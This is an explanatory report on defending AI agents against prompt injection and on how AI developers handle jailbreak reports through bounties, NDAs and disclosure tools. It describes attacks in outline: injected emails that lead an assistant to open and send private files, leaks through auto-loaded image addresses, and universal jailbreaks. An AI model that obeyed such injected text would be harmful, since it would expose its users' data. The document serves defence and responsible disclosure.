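Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote the shortest of the main checklists, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). It describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data from an AI agent (a model that can use tools): the agent can access private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out.

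A simple formula shows why removing one condition is enough. The chance that one malicious email leads to a theft is

P(theft) = r × f × a × s

where r is the chance that the agent reads the email, f the chance that it then follows the instructions, a the chance that it can open the private file, and s the chance that it can send the contents out. Each is the chance of that step given the steps before it. Even when f is low, an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed if the other steps are possible. If the deployer removes every way to send data out, s is zero, and so is the chance of theft, however many emails the attacker sends and however well they are worded. Safety training lowers f, but attackers can raise it again by finding better wording. They can't restore a missing tool that way.

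Willison's conditions cover only theft. An assistant with no way to send data out could still delete its user's mail on an attacker's instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published four months later, widened the last condition to include such actions. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
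- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

A new session starts when the agent's working text is cleared. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires at least some supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The deployer could remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. To restrict C, the deployer could let it write only to trusted recipients or require a person to check each draft. An agent can also change properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it connects to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way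 because text from the web remains in the session.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers more than theft. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent with no private data could still do damage, for instance by reading a malicious web page and then posting spam in a company's name. One of the rule's creators accepted the objection and described the rule as a minimum. Meta's article also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle of giving a program only the access its job requires.

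### Longer lists from OWASP and ETSI

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a much broader list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications (products built on large language models). It lists risks, which readers can easily turn into questions. For example, the entry on excessive agency becomes "Does the assistant have any function, permission or freedom to act that its job doesn't need?"

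The list is only partly structural. The October 2023 edition (OWASP, 2023) also contains attack scenarios, including a few words of sample attack text, and links to research on attacks.

OWASP added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, separate from its older Top 10 for LLM applications. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the newest edition of the LLM list by the security company Invicti, the LLM list covers models that serve as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, using tools and carrying memory between sessions.

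Some of the risks in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* are familiar, such as hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity or privileges. The list also includes poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, unexpected code execution and supply chain weaknesses. Tenable (2025) explains the other three. In a cascading failure, one agent's error spreads through the agents connected to it. In human-agent trust exploitation, an agent's confident explanation misleads a person into approving something dangerous. A rogue agent is a compromised one that acts against its original purpose. The list also introduces the principle of "least agency", which Aikido summarises as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

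A more formal document, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, comes from ETSI, a European standards body. It sets out 13 principles in five phases, from design to end of life. It also indicates who is primarily responsible for each principle, which is useful when a developer and a deployer each control part of the system. The principles include assessing threats, securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, testing, and monitoring the system's behaviour. An earlier version from April 2025 expanded the 13 principles into 72 more detailed ones (ETSI, 2025).

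ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and set 30 September 2026 as the date for withdrawing conflicting national standards. The standard excludes systems that academics build only for research and don't plan to deploy. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to guidelines from British and American security agencies and to a UK government code of practice.

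### Ten questions about the email assistant

The assistant that sent a tester the canteen menu shows how a deployer could use these documents. The table gives more details of the assistant's design and lists ten questions about it.

| Question | Answer | Risk | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can strangers' text reach the model? | Yes, in any incoming email | A stranger can give it instructions | Read mail from unknown senders in a session without tools |
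| 2. Which private files can it open while reading mail? | All of its user's files | It can open a contract as easily as a menu | Let it open only files that the user selects for the task |
| 3. How can information leave? | By email, or through web images that the chat window loads automatically | An attacker can receive data even if the assistant sends no email | Restrict recipients and block automatic image loading |
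| 4. What can it change or delete? | It can permanently delete email | An attacker can destroy mail without stealing anything | Let it move mail only to a folder from which the user can restore it |
| 5. Which actions need approval? | None | The user learns of a harmful action too late | Ask before sending, and have ordinary software display the recipient and attachment |
| 6. Whose permissions does it use? | Those of an administrator account that all users share | One user's assistant might reach a colleague's files | Give each assistant its own account, with fewer rights than its user has |
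| 7. What does it remember between sessions? | Notes on every email it reads | An injected instruction can affect later sessions | Save nothing from outside mail, and let the user inspect the notes |
| 8. Who can change its tools? | A supplier can update the calendar tool at any time | An update can add a new way to send data out | Review each update before installing it |
| 9. What do the logs record? | Only its final replies | Nobody notices failed attacks | Record every attempt to use a tool and the email that came before it |
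| 10. What limits its spending? | Nothing | One email can start a long, expensive task | Cap the cost of each task |

The first three questions correspond to Willison's conditions, and the fourth adds Meta's concern with changes. The others draw on risks in the OWASP lists and on the ETSI principles about supply chains and monitoring. Question 6 also reflects OpenAI's guide for companies that use agents, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), which explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't show which actions anyone has authorised.

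A single change could have stopped the canteen-menu attack. The assistant could not have opened the menu if it had read the tester's email without tools, or if it could open only the files its user had selected. A limit on recipients would have stopped it from sending the menu to the tester. An approval screen would have given the user a chance to stop the attack.

How much usefulness each change takes away depends on the user's work. A sales team that hears mainly from new customers would lose a lot if the assistant couldn't use tools when reading strangers' mail, but might lose little by limiting the assistant to one folder of product information. A lawyer might prefer to keep the wider file access and give up tool use on strangers' mail, because most of the work involves confidential files and correspondence with known clients.

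Approval keeps the most features, but it depends on the user's attention. If a user approves 5% of malicious requests and each decision is independent, an attacker who gets 20 requests onto the screen has about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. OWASP's 2023 document warns that a compromised model may hide or alter information before the user sees it, so in the table, ordinary software displays the details of each request.

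### What three editions of the OWASP list show about shelf life

OWASP has revised its LLM list often enough to show roughly how long structural questions last. The table compares the October 2023 version with the 2025 edition, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, and with the 2026 edition, as Invicti describes it. Numbers in brackets are ranks.

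| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (1) | Same name (1) | Same name (1) |
| Insecure output handling (2) | Improper output handling (5) | Same name (10) |
| Training data poisoning (3) | Data and model poisoning (4) | Same name (5) |
| Model denial of service (4) | Unbounded consumption (10) | Same name (6) |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities (5) | Same name (3) | Supply chain (4) |
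| Sensitive information disclosure (6) | Same name (2) | Same name (2) |
| Insecure plugin design (7) | Partly merged into excessive agency | No separate entry |
| Excessive agency (8) | Same name (6) | Same name (3) |
| Overreliance (9) | Misinformation (9) | Same name (7) |
| Model theft (10) | Partly merged into unbounded consumption | No separate entry |
| No entry | System prompt leakage (7) | Hidden context exposure (8) |
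| No entry | Vector and embedding weaknesses (8) | Same name (9) |

Between 2023 and 2025, OWASP kept four entries under the same name, renamed four, partly merged two into other entries and added two. In 2026, it kept all ten subjects but moved eight to different positions, renamed one and shortened the supply chain heading.

The number of old entries kept in the 2025 list depends on how much of an entry must remain for it to count as kept. Pillar Security describes the plugin and model theft entries as removed, with some of their content moved elsewhere, and considers the misinformation entry to cover overreliance only partly. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* also describes model theft as dropped.

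Eight of the ten subjects from 2023 still had their own entries three years later, on a generous count. That implies a half-life of about nine years if entries disappear at a steady rate. Counting only the four that kept essentially the same name gives a half-life of just over two years. Ten entries are too few for a precise estimate, and a committee may keep a heading out of habit. But even two years is long compared with the weeks a developer can take to block a known attack string.

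The content under the headings is better evidence than the names. In 2023, OWASP attributed excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) lists the same three causes for the 2026 entry. The main advice also survived, so a deployer who followed the 2023 edition by limiting the model's access and requiring approval before it sent email would have little reason to undo either change now.

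The examples needed updating much sooner. About two months after the first version, OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) reported that the team had addressed 35 suggestions, updated examples and clarified how related risks differ.

A checklist mostly ages by becoming incomplete. The 2026 entry on prompt injection has been widened to include instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that persist in an agent's memory. It is still worth asking about text from outside senders, but a deployer who asks only about that could miss an attack hidden in an image.

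### Evidence that design changes work

Repairs to real products provide the most direct evidence. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which someone found this kind of data theft in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave, which they could do without first training the model to recognise the attacker's wording.

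Willison collected these cases because they fit his pattern, so they don't show what share of all attacks it covers or how many products met all three conditions without suffering a theft. New cases and discussions have kept appearing. Willison had filed 21 posts under the three conditions by January 2026, and his blog listed 30 by September. Some of these posts discuss products in general, so the increase doesn't measure the number of attacks.

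Filters offer less reliable protection. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. When Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, human attackers defeated all of them. The attackers were 500 participants in an online competition with a $20,000 prize fund. This result supports limiting what a fooled model can do, but it doesn't test any of the checklists, because the researchers didn't compare systems with different permissions.

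Researchers have also designed systems that aim to keep useful tools while limiting what untrusted text can influence. Willison points application developers to two papers from 2025. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes ways to arrange an agent so that text it reads cannot trigger important actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, from Google DeepMind, presents CaMeL, a system that works out the steps of a task from the user's request so that text it reads later can't add new ones. Willison introduced CaMeL as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

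Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The software could fix the plan before the model sees any message: fetch the mail, summarise it and display the result. An email that tells the assistant to open a file would have no effect on the plan, because opening files isn't one of the steps, but it could still corrupt the summary. If the user instead says "Do what Maria asks in her email", the software can't plan the steps without reading Maria's message. It would have to refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or let the email influence what happens next.

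Such designs help only if somebody controls the whole system. Many users now combine tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. One supplier's tool may read private files while another's fetches web pages. Neither supplier can see that the user has combined the dangerous conditions, so Willison advises users to avoid the combination themselves.

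Repairs and sound reasoning don't establish that organisations with checklists suffer fewer breaches, and OWASP's incident data can't either. According to Invicti, OWASP's team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for the 2026 edition, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These incidents show which kinds of problem appear in public records. To measure the benefit of a checklist, researchers would also need to know who had used one and how many similar systems had no incident. They would have to account for careful companies, which are more likely to adopt a checklist and might also detect and report more attacks.

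### What attackers can learn from a checklist

A public checklist also shows attackers where to look. Someone who reads Willison's conditions could limit their search to assistants that open private files and read email. The agentic list could suggest less obvious targets, such as an agent's memory.

Attackers gain less from a structural checklist than from a working attack string, because they still have to find a vulnerable product and write an attack. They can also easily discover the general conditions the checklist describes, since companies advertise that their assistants can read mail and use files. Deployers can act on the checklist's questions at once because they know how their systems work.

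A completed checklist is much more sensitive than a blank one. If it showed that the email assistant uses an administrator's account and logs only its replies, an attacker could learn from it what to try and how to avoid notice. Deployers have good reason to keep their answers private until they have made the changes, but they shouldn't rely on that secrecy. OWASP's 2026 edition advises them to assume that outsiders can discover instructions and other material hidden in a model's context.

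### When the answers are wrong

An engineer can answer a checklist question honestly and still be mistaken. After removing an assistant's email tool, the engineer might record that the assistant has no way to send data out. But if the chat window automatically loads images from the web, an injected instruction can make the model write an image address that contains private text. The attacker's server receives that text when the window requests the image. Willison describes the possible routes as almost limitless, since even a link that the user clicks can carry information.

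A reviewer who checks only how tools combine can also miss a risk that a single tool creates. One tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, met all three of Willison's conditions by itself. It could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private code and publish proposed changes.

Tests can catch such errors, some without an attack string. A tester can log in with the assistant's account and try to open a forbidden file without involving the model. If the file opens, the permissions are wrong. The tester can also place a harmless marked image address in a reply and check whether the chat window requests it. These tests show whether the limits outside the model hold, whatever the model does. Tests with real attacks can still find routes that nobody thought to include in the checklist.

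ETSI includes testing among its 13 principles and has a companion document on checking whether a system meets the standard. OWASP has also accepted a donated Agent Control Standard, which it describes as extending its guidance towards enforcement while an agent is running (OWASP, 2026). With that kind of enforcement, the answer "It can't send files to strangers" would describe a rule that software applies to each action, so the deployer wouldn't have to rely on an engineer's memory of the design.

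### When people follow the list instead of thinking

A deployer could satisfy Meta's rule by removing an agent's access to private data but overlook Willison's objection that the agent could still do harm by changing things. Similarly, a company following a long standard might document its prompts, name a responsible person and schedule its updates, but leave the assistant with access to every file because a customer likes the feature.

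The rankings in a list can also mislead. OWASP's 2026 ranking gives practitioners' votes three times the weight of incident data. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, even though it was near the top by incident count. Misinformation finished seventh overall, so a company working down the list might reach it long after it had started to cause problems.

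OWASP argues that the count for prompt injection is low because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the databases may also miss attacks that succeed. OpenAI, for example, generally doesn't assign public vulnerability numbers to problems on its own servers. A low count could therefore reflect good defences, poor records or both, so a deployer can learn little from it about the risk to a particular product.

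A checklist would be harder to complete mechanically if it required a reason and a design change for each unsatisfactory answer. "A person approves each message after software displays the recipient and attachment" is more useful to a reviewer than "Yes, a person approves each message" because it describes a step the reviewer can check. It also takes longer to write, and a company under pressure to release its product may still accept the shorter answer.

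### A chatbot with nothing to steal

Most of these questions are about limiting what an outsider can do through a user's assistant. They offer much less protection when the user is the attacker. A general chatbot with no private files, tools or memory easily satisfies Meta's rule, and none of Willison's conditions applies to it in a worrying way. A user could still jailbreak it and get instructions for making a weapon. Restricting the chatbot's access to other systems doesn't prevent this harm, because the harm comes from the answer itself.

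Willison treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate problems and warns that developers who confuse them may ignore prompt injection because they think it's irrelevant to their products. OWASP's 2023 edition classes both as prompt injection and calls jailbreaking the "direct" form. Its readers could easily expect the same access controls to solve both. Meta says explicitly that its rule isn't sufficient protection against attacker uplift.

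Some structural questions do apply to a general chatbot. A developer can ask whether a separate classifier checks answers before users see them, whether it can block a newly reported technique without replacing the model, whether it can connect repeated attempts from several accounts, and whether the most dangerous abilities are limited to approved users. Each "no" identifies a specific improvement. Even if there is a classifier, the developer can find out how many harmful answers it lets through only by attacking it.

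## Where a finding can be reported, and on what terms

An outside tester who gets a harmful answer past a chatbot's safeguards needs to tell the developer without telling attackers. Software companies have a standard procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure. AI developers use it for ordinary flaws in their websites and products, but most don't extend it to jailbreaks.

### From report to advisory

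The finder first sends the company enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The company confirms the flaw and works on a fix while both sides keep it secret under an embargo. The company then releases the fix with an advisory, a public notice of what customers need to update, and the finder can publish too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) applies this procedure to the company's own websites and online systems. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to fix a confirmed flaw as far as feasible. The finder must keep the flaw secret until Anthropic gives written notice. The company says it supports the finder's right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no maximum length for the embargo, so a finder who wants a firm date has to negotiate one.

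OpenAI runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes a recent case there. Researchers at the security company Hacktron AI, working with Claude, used a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum to reach an employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code. They proved their access by submitting a proposed change to the code, without exploring sensitive information. Nobody could reasonably dispute the finding, because an outsider's proposal had appeared in a private repository. OpenAI reviewed its security and fixed the flaws.

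Coordination gets harder when several companies ship the same faulty code, because the finder may not know who they all are. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped with this. It accepts reports, arranges fixes with the affected companies, helps them keep to an embargo and makes sure an advisory follows.

Suppose one company can fix a shared flaw in two weeks and another needs ten. If the finder publishes after two weeks, attackers can use the advisory against the second company's customers for eight weeks. Waiting ten weeks prevents this, but an attacker could still find the flaw independently in the meantime, so someone has to choose a publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that under this system no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

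### Why jailbreaks fit the procedure badly

The company and the finder first have to agree that there is a serious flaw. For software, they can start from a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the industry had no such agreement on jailbreaks, so developers had no common standard for deciding which to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. For example, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. The draft severity scales published since then would give a company and a finder criteria to argue about, though the two could still score the same jailbreak differently.

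It is also unclear when the embargo should end. A software company can name the version that removes a flaw, but a developer that retrains a classifier can usually say only that the classifier now blocks most attempts, as Anthropic did after repairing Fable 5. The finder might see the attempts that still succeed as proof that the repair is unfinished, while the developer might consider them harmless.

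Reporting is hardest when a flaw affects several companies. One jailbreak may work on models from several developers, and on open-weight copies that no developer can update. If it does, a finder who waits until every copy is fixed will never publish. In its policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each, which leaves the finder to do the coordinating that CERT/CC does for software.

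### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI has two safety programmes with very different scopes. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March, covers prompt injection but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). An injection qualifies if it takes over a victim's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful at least 50% of the time. That threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it could exclude real dangers. If an injected email works 20% of the time and an attacker sends ten, the chance of at least one success is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming independent attempts.

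OpenAI accepts reports of biology jailbreaks through a private programme. In the round that opened in April 2026, testers had to find one prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biology safety questions from a clean chat, without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would get $25,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. For the April round, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* specified that the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

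Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic gives accepted testers the questions and free access to a version of the model with its current classifiers. It uses an internal rubric to set each reward on a sliding scale.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

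Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is far more open. It launched on HackerOne, a bounty platform, when the model returned to sale, but it pays no bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers.

| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Terms |
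|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal, in biology | Approved applicants; NDA; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | None (covers prompt injection and other risks) | Open to the public |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, in biology | Approved applicants; NDA; up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Fable 5, in cybersecurity | Open to anyone; no NDA; no payment; publication at a coordinated time |

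Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's two programmes differ because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. After the government's intervention over Fable 5, the company had a strong incentive to show that it handled cybersecurity jailbreaks well. Anthropic announced the cyber programme in the same post as the model's return, which supports their view. But the type of harm could also explain some of the difference, because companies can patch software that a jailbroken model helped someone attack, while nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon.

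Testers whose findings fit none of these programmes can still email Anthropic, whose 2025 policy invites reports of jailbreaks with enough detail to replicate them. This option qualifies Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that testers outside the bounties have no safe way to report a biology jailbreak to developers. But adversarial testing of models is outside the policy's scope, so it is unclear whether someone who emails a jailbreak can count on the three-day acknowledgement or the policy's legal protection.

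Ordinary security flaws still attract much larger rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its maximum reward for an exceptional software flaw to that amount in November. On average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled. The announcement concerned software vulnerabilities, so it doesn't give people who find jailbreaks a new place to report them.

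### Google, SpaceXAI and Meta

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google's programme does, however, accept three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines, and sends problems with the content of answers to other channels, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

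Google says it leaves jailbreaks out because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found. Google's reason is stronger if a fix means removing the underlying weakness. Even then, the possibility of a slow or incomplete repair doesn't explain why the developer shouldn't have a proper way to receive the report.

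Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but doesn't guarantee that it will act on a submission. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer, so they don't suit a tester who needs to explain a universal jailbreak, a method that could produce thousands of answers.

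SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

After a single unanswered email, a tester can't tell whether SpaceXAI read the report or fixed the problem, and so might lose confidence in the channel. If the tester then publishes, the developer may learn of the attack at the same time as everyone else.

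Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits could contribute to such silence. Legal scholars have warned that a record of a model's risks might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI retreated from its support after public criticism. The testimony makes the motive plausible for the industry, but it isn't specific evidence about how SpaceXAI handles reports sent to it.

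The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, also found weak risk assessment across the industry. In its summer 2026 index, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ each, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover more than reporting channels, which may be why Google DeepMind scored as well as two companies with jailbreak bounties.

### The case for confidentiality

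Developers have good reasons to ask for some secrecy. The main one, which the critics accept, is that attackers could use a jailbreak published before the developer fixes the flaw. Attackers can also adapt a jailbreak after the fix, so a developer could reasonably want the exact text kept secret for longer than a software company would.

Bounty programmes also give testers information that attackers lack. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round in which participants attacked classifiers that the company hadn't yet deployed. Publishing their results would have shown attackers how to get past a defence before it had protected anyone. The question set needs protection too, because if it were published, a developer could no longer tell whether later testers had found a general method or had prepared for the known questions. A successful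 test in biology may also produce text that is dangerous in itself.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. They object to NDAs that also stop a tester from describing the work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, or from warning a government or another developer. Forbidding testers to reveal that a fixed jailbreak existed does little to slow attackers, but it keeps customers and policymakers from learning how often safeguards fail. Because a successful jailbreak embarrasses the developer that grades it, Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the present terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

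The rule on other developers is especially hard to justify. Under Anthropic's general security policy, researchers may report similar flaws in other companies' services, and Anthropic promises never to restrict this. Its biology bounty has no such exception. A participant who found that a jailbreak of Claude also worked on Gemini would appear to need Anthropic's consent before warning Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, which may deter a cautious tester from reporting.

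Strict terms can also drive testers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially when payment is uncertain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar complaints on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, though forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stayed away. Testers who do stay away can post a jailbreak online or sell it instead. Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could push people towards the black market.

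### Legal protection for testers

A tester has to ask a model how to make a weapon to find out whether it will explain, but developers' usage policies forbid such requests. The tester risks losing their account and possibly facing a legal claim. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules.

Anthropic's security policy requires testers, among other conditions, to avoid damaging systems, go no further than they need to prove the flaw, and not demand payment in exchange for disclosure. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. These rules suit website testing, where "no further than necessary" might mean opening one record instead of a thousand. But showing that a jailbreak is universal requires getting many harmful answers, so the most convincing evidence could look like the worst misuse.

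Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbours may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from standard security channels. Longpre and colleagues regard legal protection for good-faith researchers as essential. Their work builds on a 2025 paper, also led by Longpre, that addressed the reporting of AI flaws in general, including those outside the usual definition of a security vulnerability. An equally broad safe harbour would protect people who report dangerous answers as well as those who report stolen passwords.

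A company's promise can't override criminal law. If a tester gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material, keeping the image as evidence may be a crime, and attaching it to a report could be a separate crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain what to do in this situation.

### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many recipients

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Three let people report anonymously: Anthropic's software disclosure form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The counts cover general reporting systems, not the biology bounties, so a company whose system is among the nine can still prohibit bounty participants from publishing.

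Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about bodies such as CERT/CC. The reporting forms also varied widely. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the one from MITRE's ATLAS project had 53. Anyone warning several organisations had to re-enter much of the same information each time.

Report forms with more fields don't always produce more useful reports. Developers told the team they need to know the model, its version and how the tester accessed it, because a model such as Claude is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. Only CERT/CC and Google recorded whether the finder had published the problem or was about to, which recipients considered critical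 for deciding what to handle first.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and CERT/CC. Security researchers tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found. People reporting flaws wanted a short form, but those receiving the reports wanted detail.

The resulting tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to satisfy both. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the third, the tool shows guidance on the proper authorities and the report goes no further. The other answers determine which questions appear next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

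Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that works on two companies' chatbots. In a FLARE-AI report, the tester names both models, describes the method and states what happened. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report, and the tester chooses among them. FLARE-AI then sends each one the same report, through a direct connection or by email, in a format that software can read and sort. The tester can also download the report without sending it anywhere, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

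This solves the problem of repeated forms, but wide distribution makes a secret harder to keep. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a report before the repair, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

for n recipients. That is about 18% with ten recipients and 45% with 30. The 2% is invented, but the pattern is a reason to send a working jailbreak only to those who can repair it. Others could get a general warning first. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the risk that attackers might seek out collections of unpatched flaws, and that people might abuse the distribution system.

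FLARE-AI's designers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted mostly North American and European organisations, and smaller developers may lack the staff to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. Several recipients have committed to integrating it, but a developer can still ignore a well-organised report. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) call testing "merely a performative exercise" if the organisation doesn't track the findings, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems.

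### Sharing between developers and the US clearinghouse

Developers could spare testers some of this work by passing reports to one another. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share jailbreak data and fixes. It is hard to tell how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but confidential sharing would leave little evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish figures on their use of the agreement.

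Competition discourages developers from sharing findings, because a developer that warns a rival gives up a chance to look safer and admits that its own model failed. But governments may respond to a jailbreak of one company's model by restricting the whole industry, so every developer has some interest in its rivals fixing their flaws.

The US government's "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" is meant for flaws in software, not for findings such as a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Treasury to form the clearinghouse with other agencies and volunteers from industry. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* dates its launch, under the name Gold Eagle, to 14 July. Participants use AI models to find software flaws, then coordinate checking and repairing them, especially in critical infrastructure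 such as banks and utilities.

A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle was meant to avoid wasting resources on the same vulnerabilities (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). It can coordinate repairs but can't generally order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). At launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

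The Gold Eagle announcement also left open the terms that matter most to a finder. According to Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, it didn't say how long participants would keep findings to themselves, what they would eventually publish or whether software companies could warn their customers in the meantime. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

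Anthropic has agreed to take part in Gold Eagle. It has separately promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. This promise gives the US government information about one developer's jailbreaks, on terms the developer chose, but it doesn't give outside testers a place to report jailbreaks they find.

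### An independent body for jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that developers could make now and a new institution for later. Developers would narrow their NDAs, publish their criteria for judging severity, accept reports all year on a wide range of harms, and routinely share jailbreak data and fixes with each other. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals from testers who think a developer has underrated their finding. If the company's leadership overruled the expert, published statistics would include that decision.

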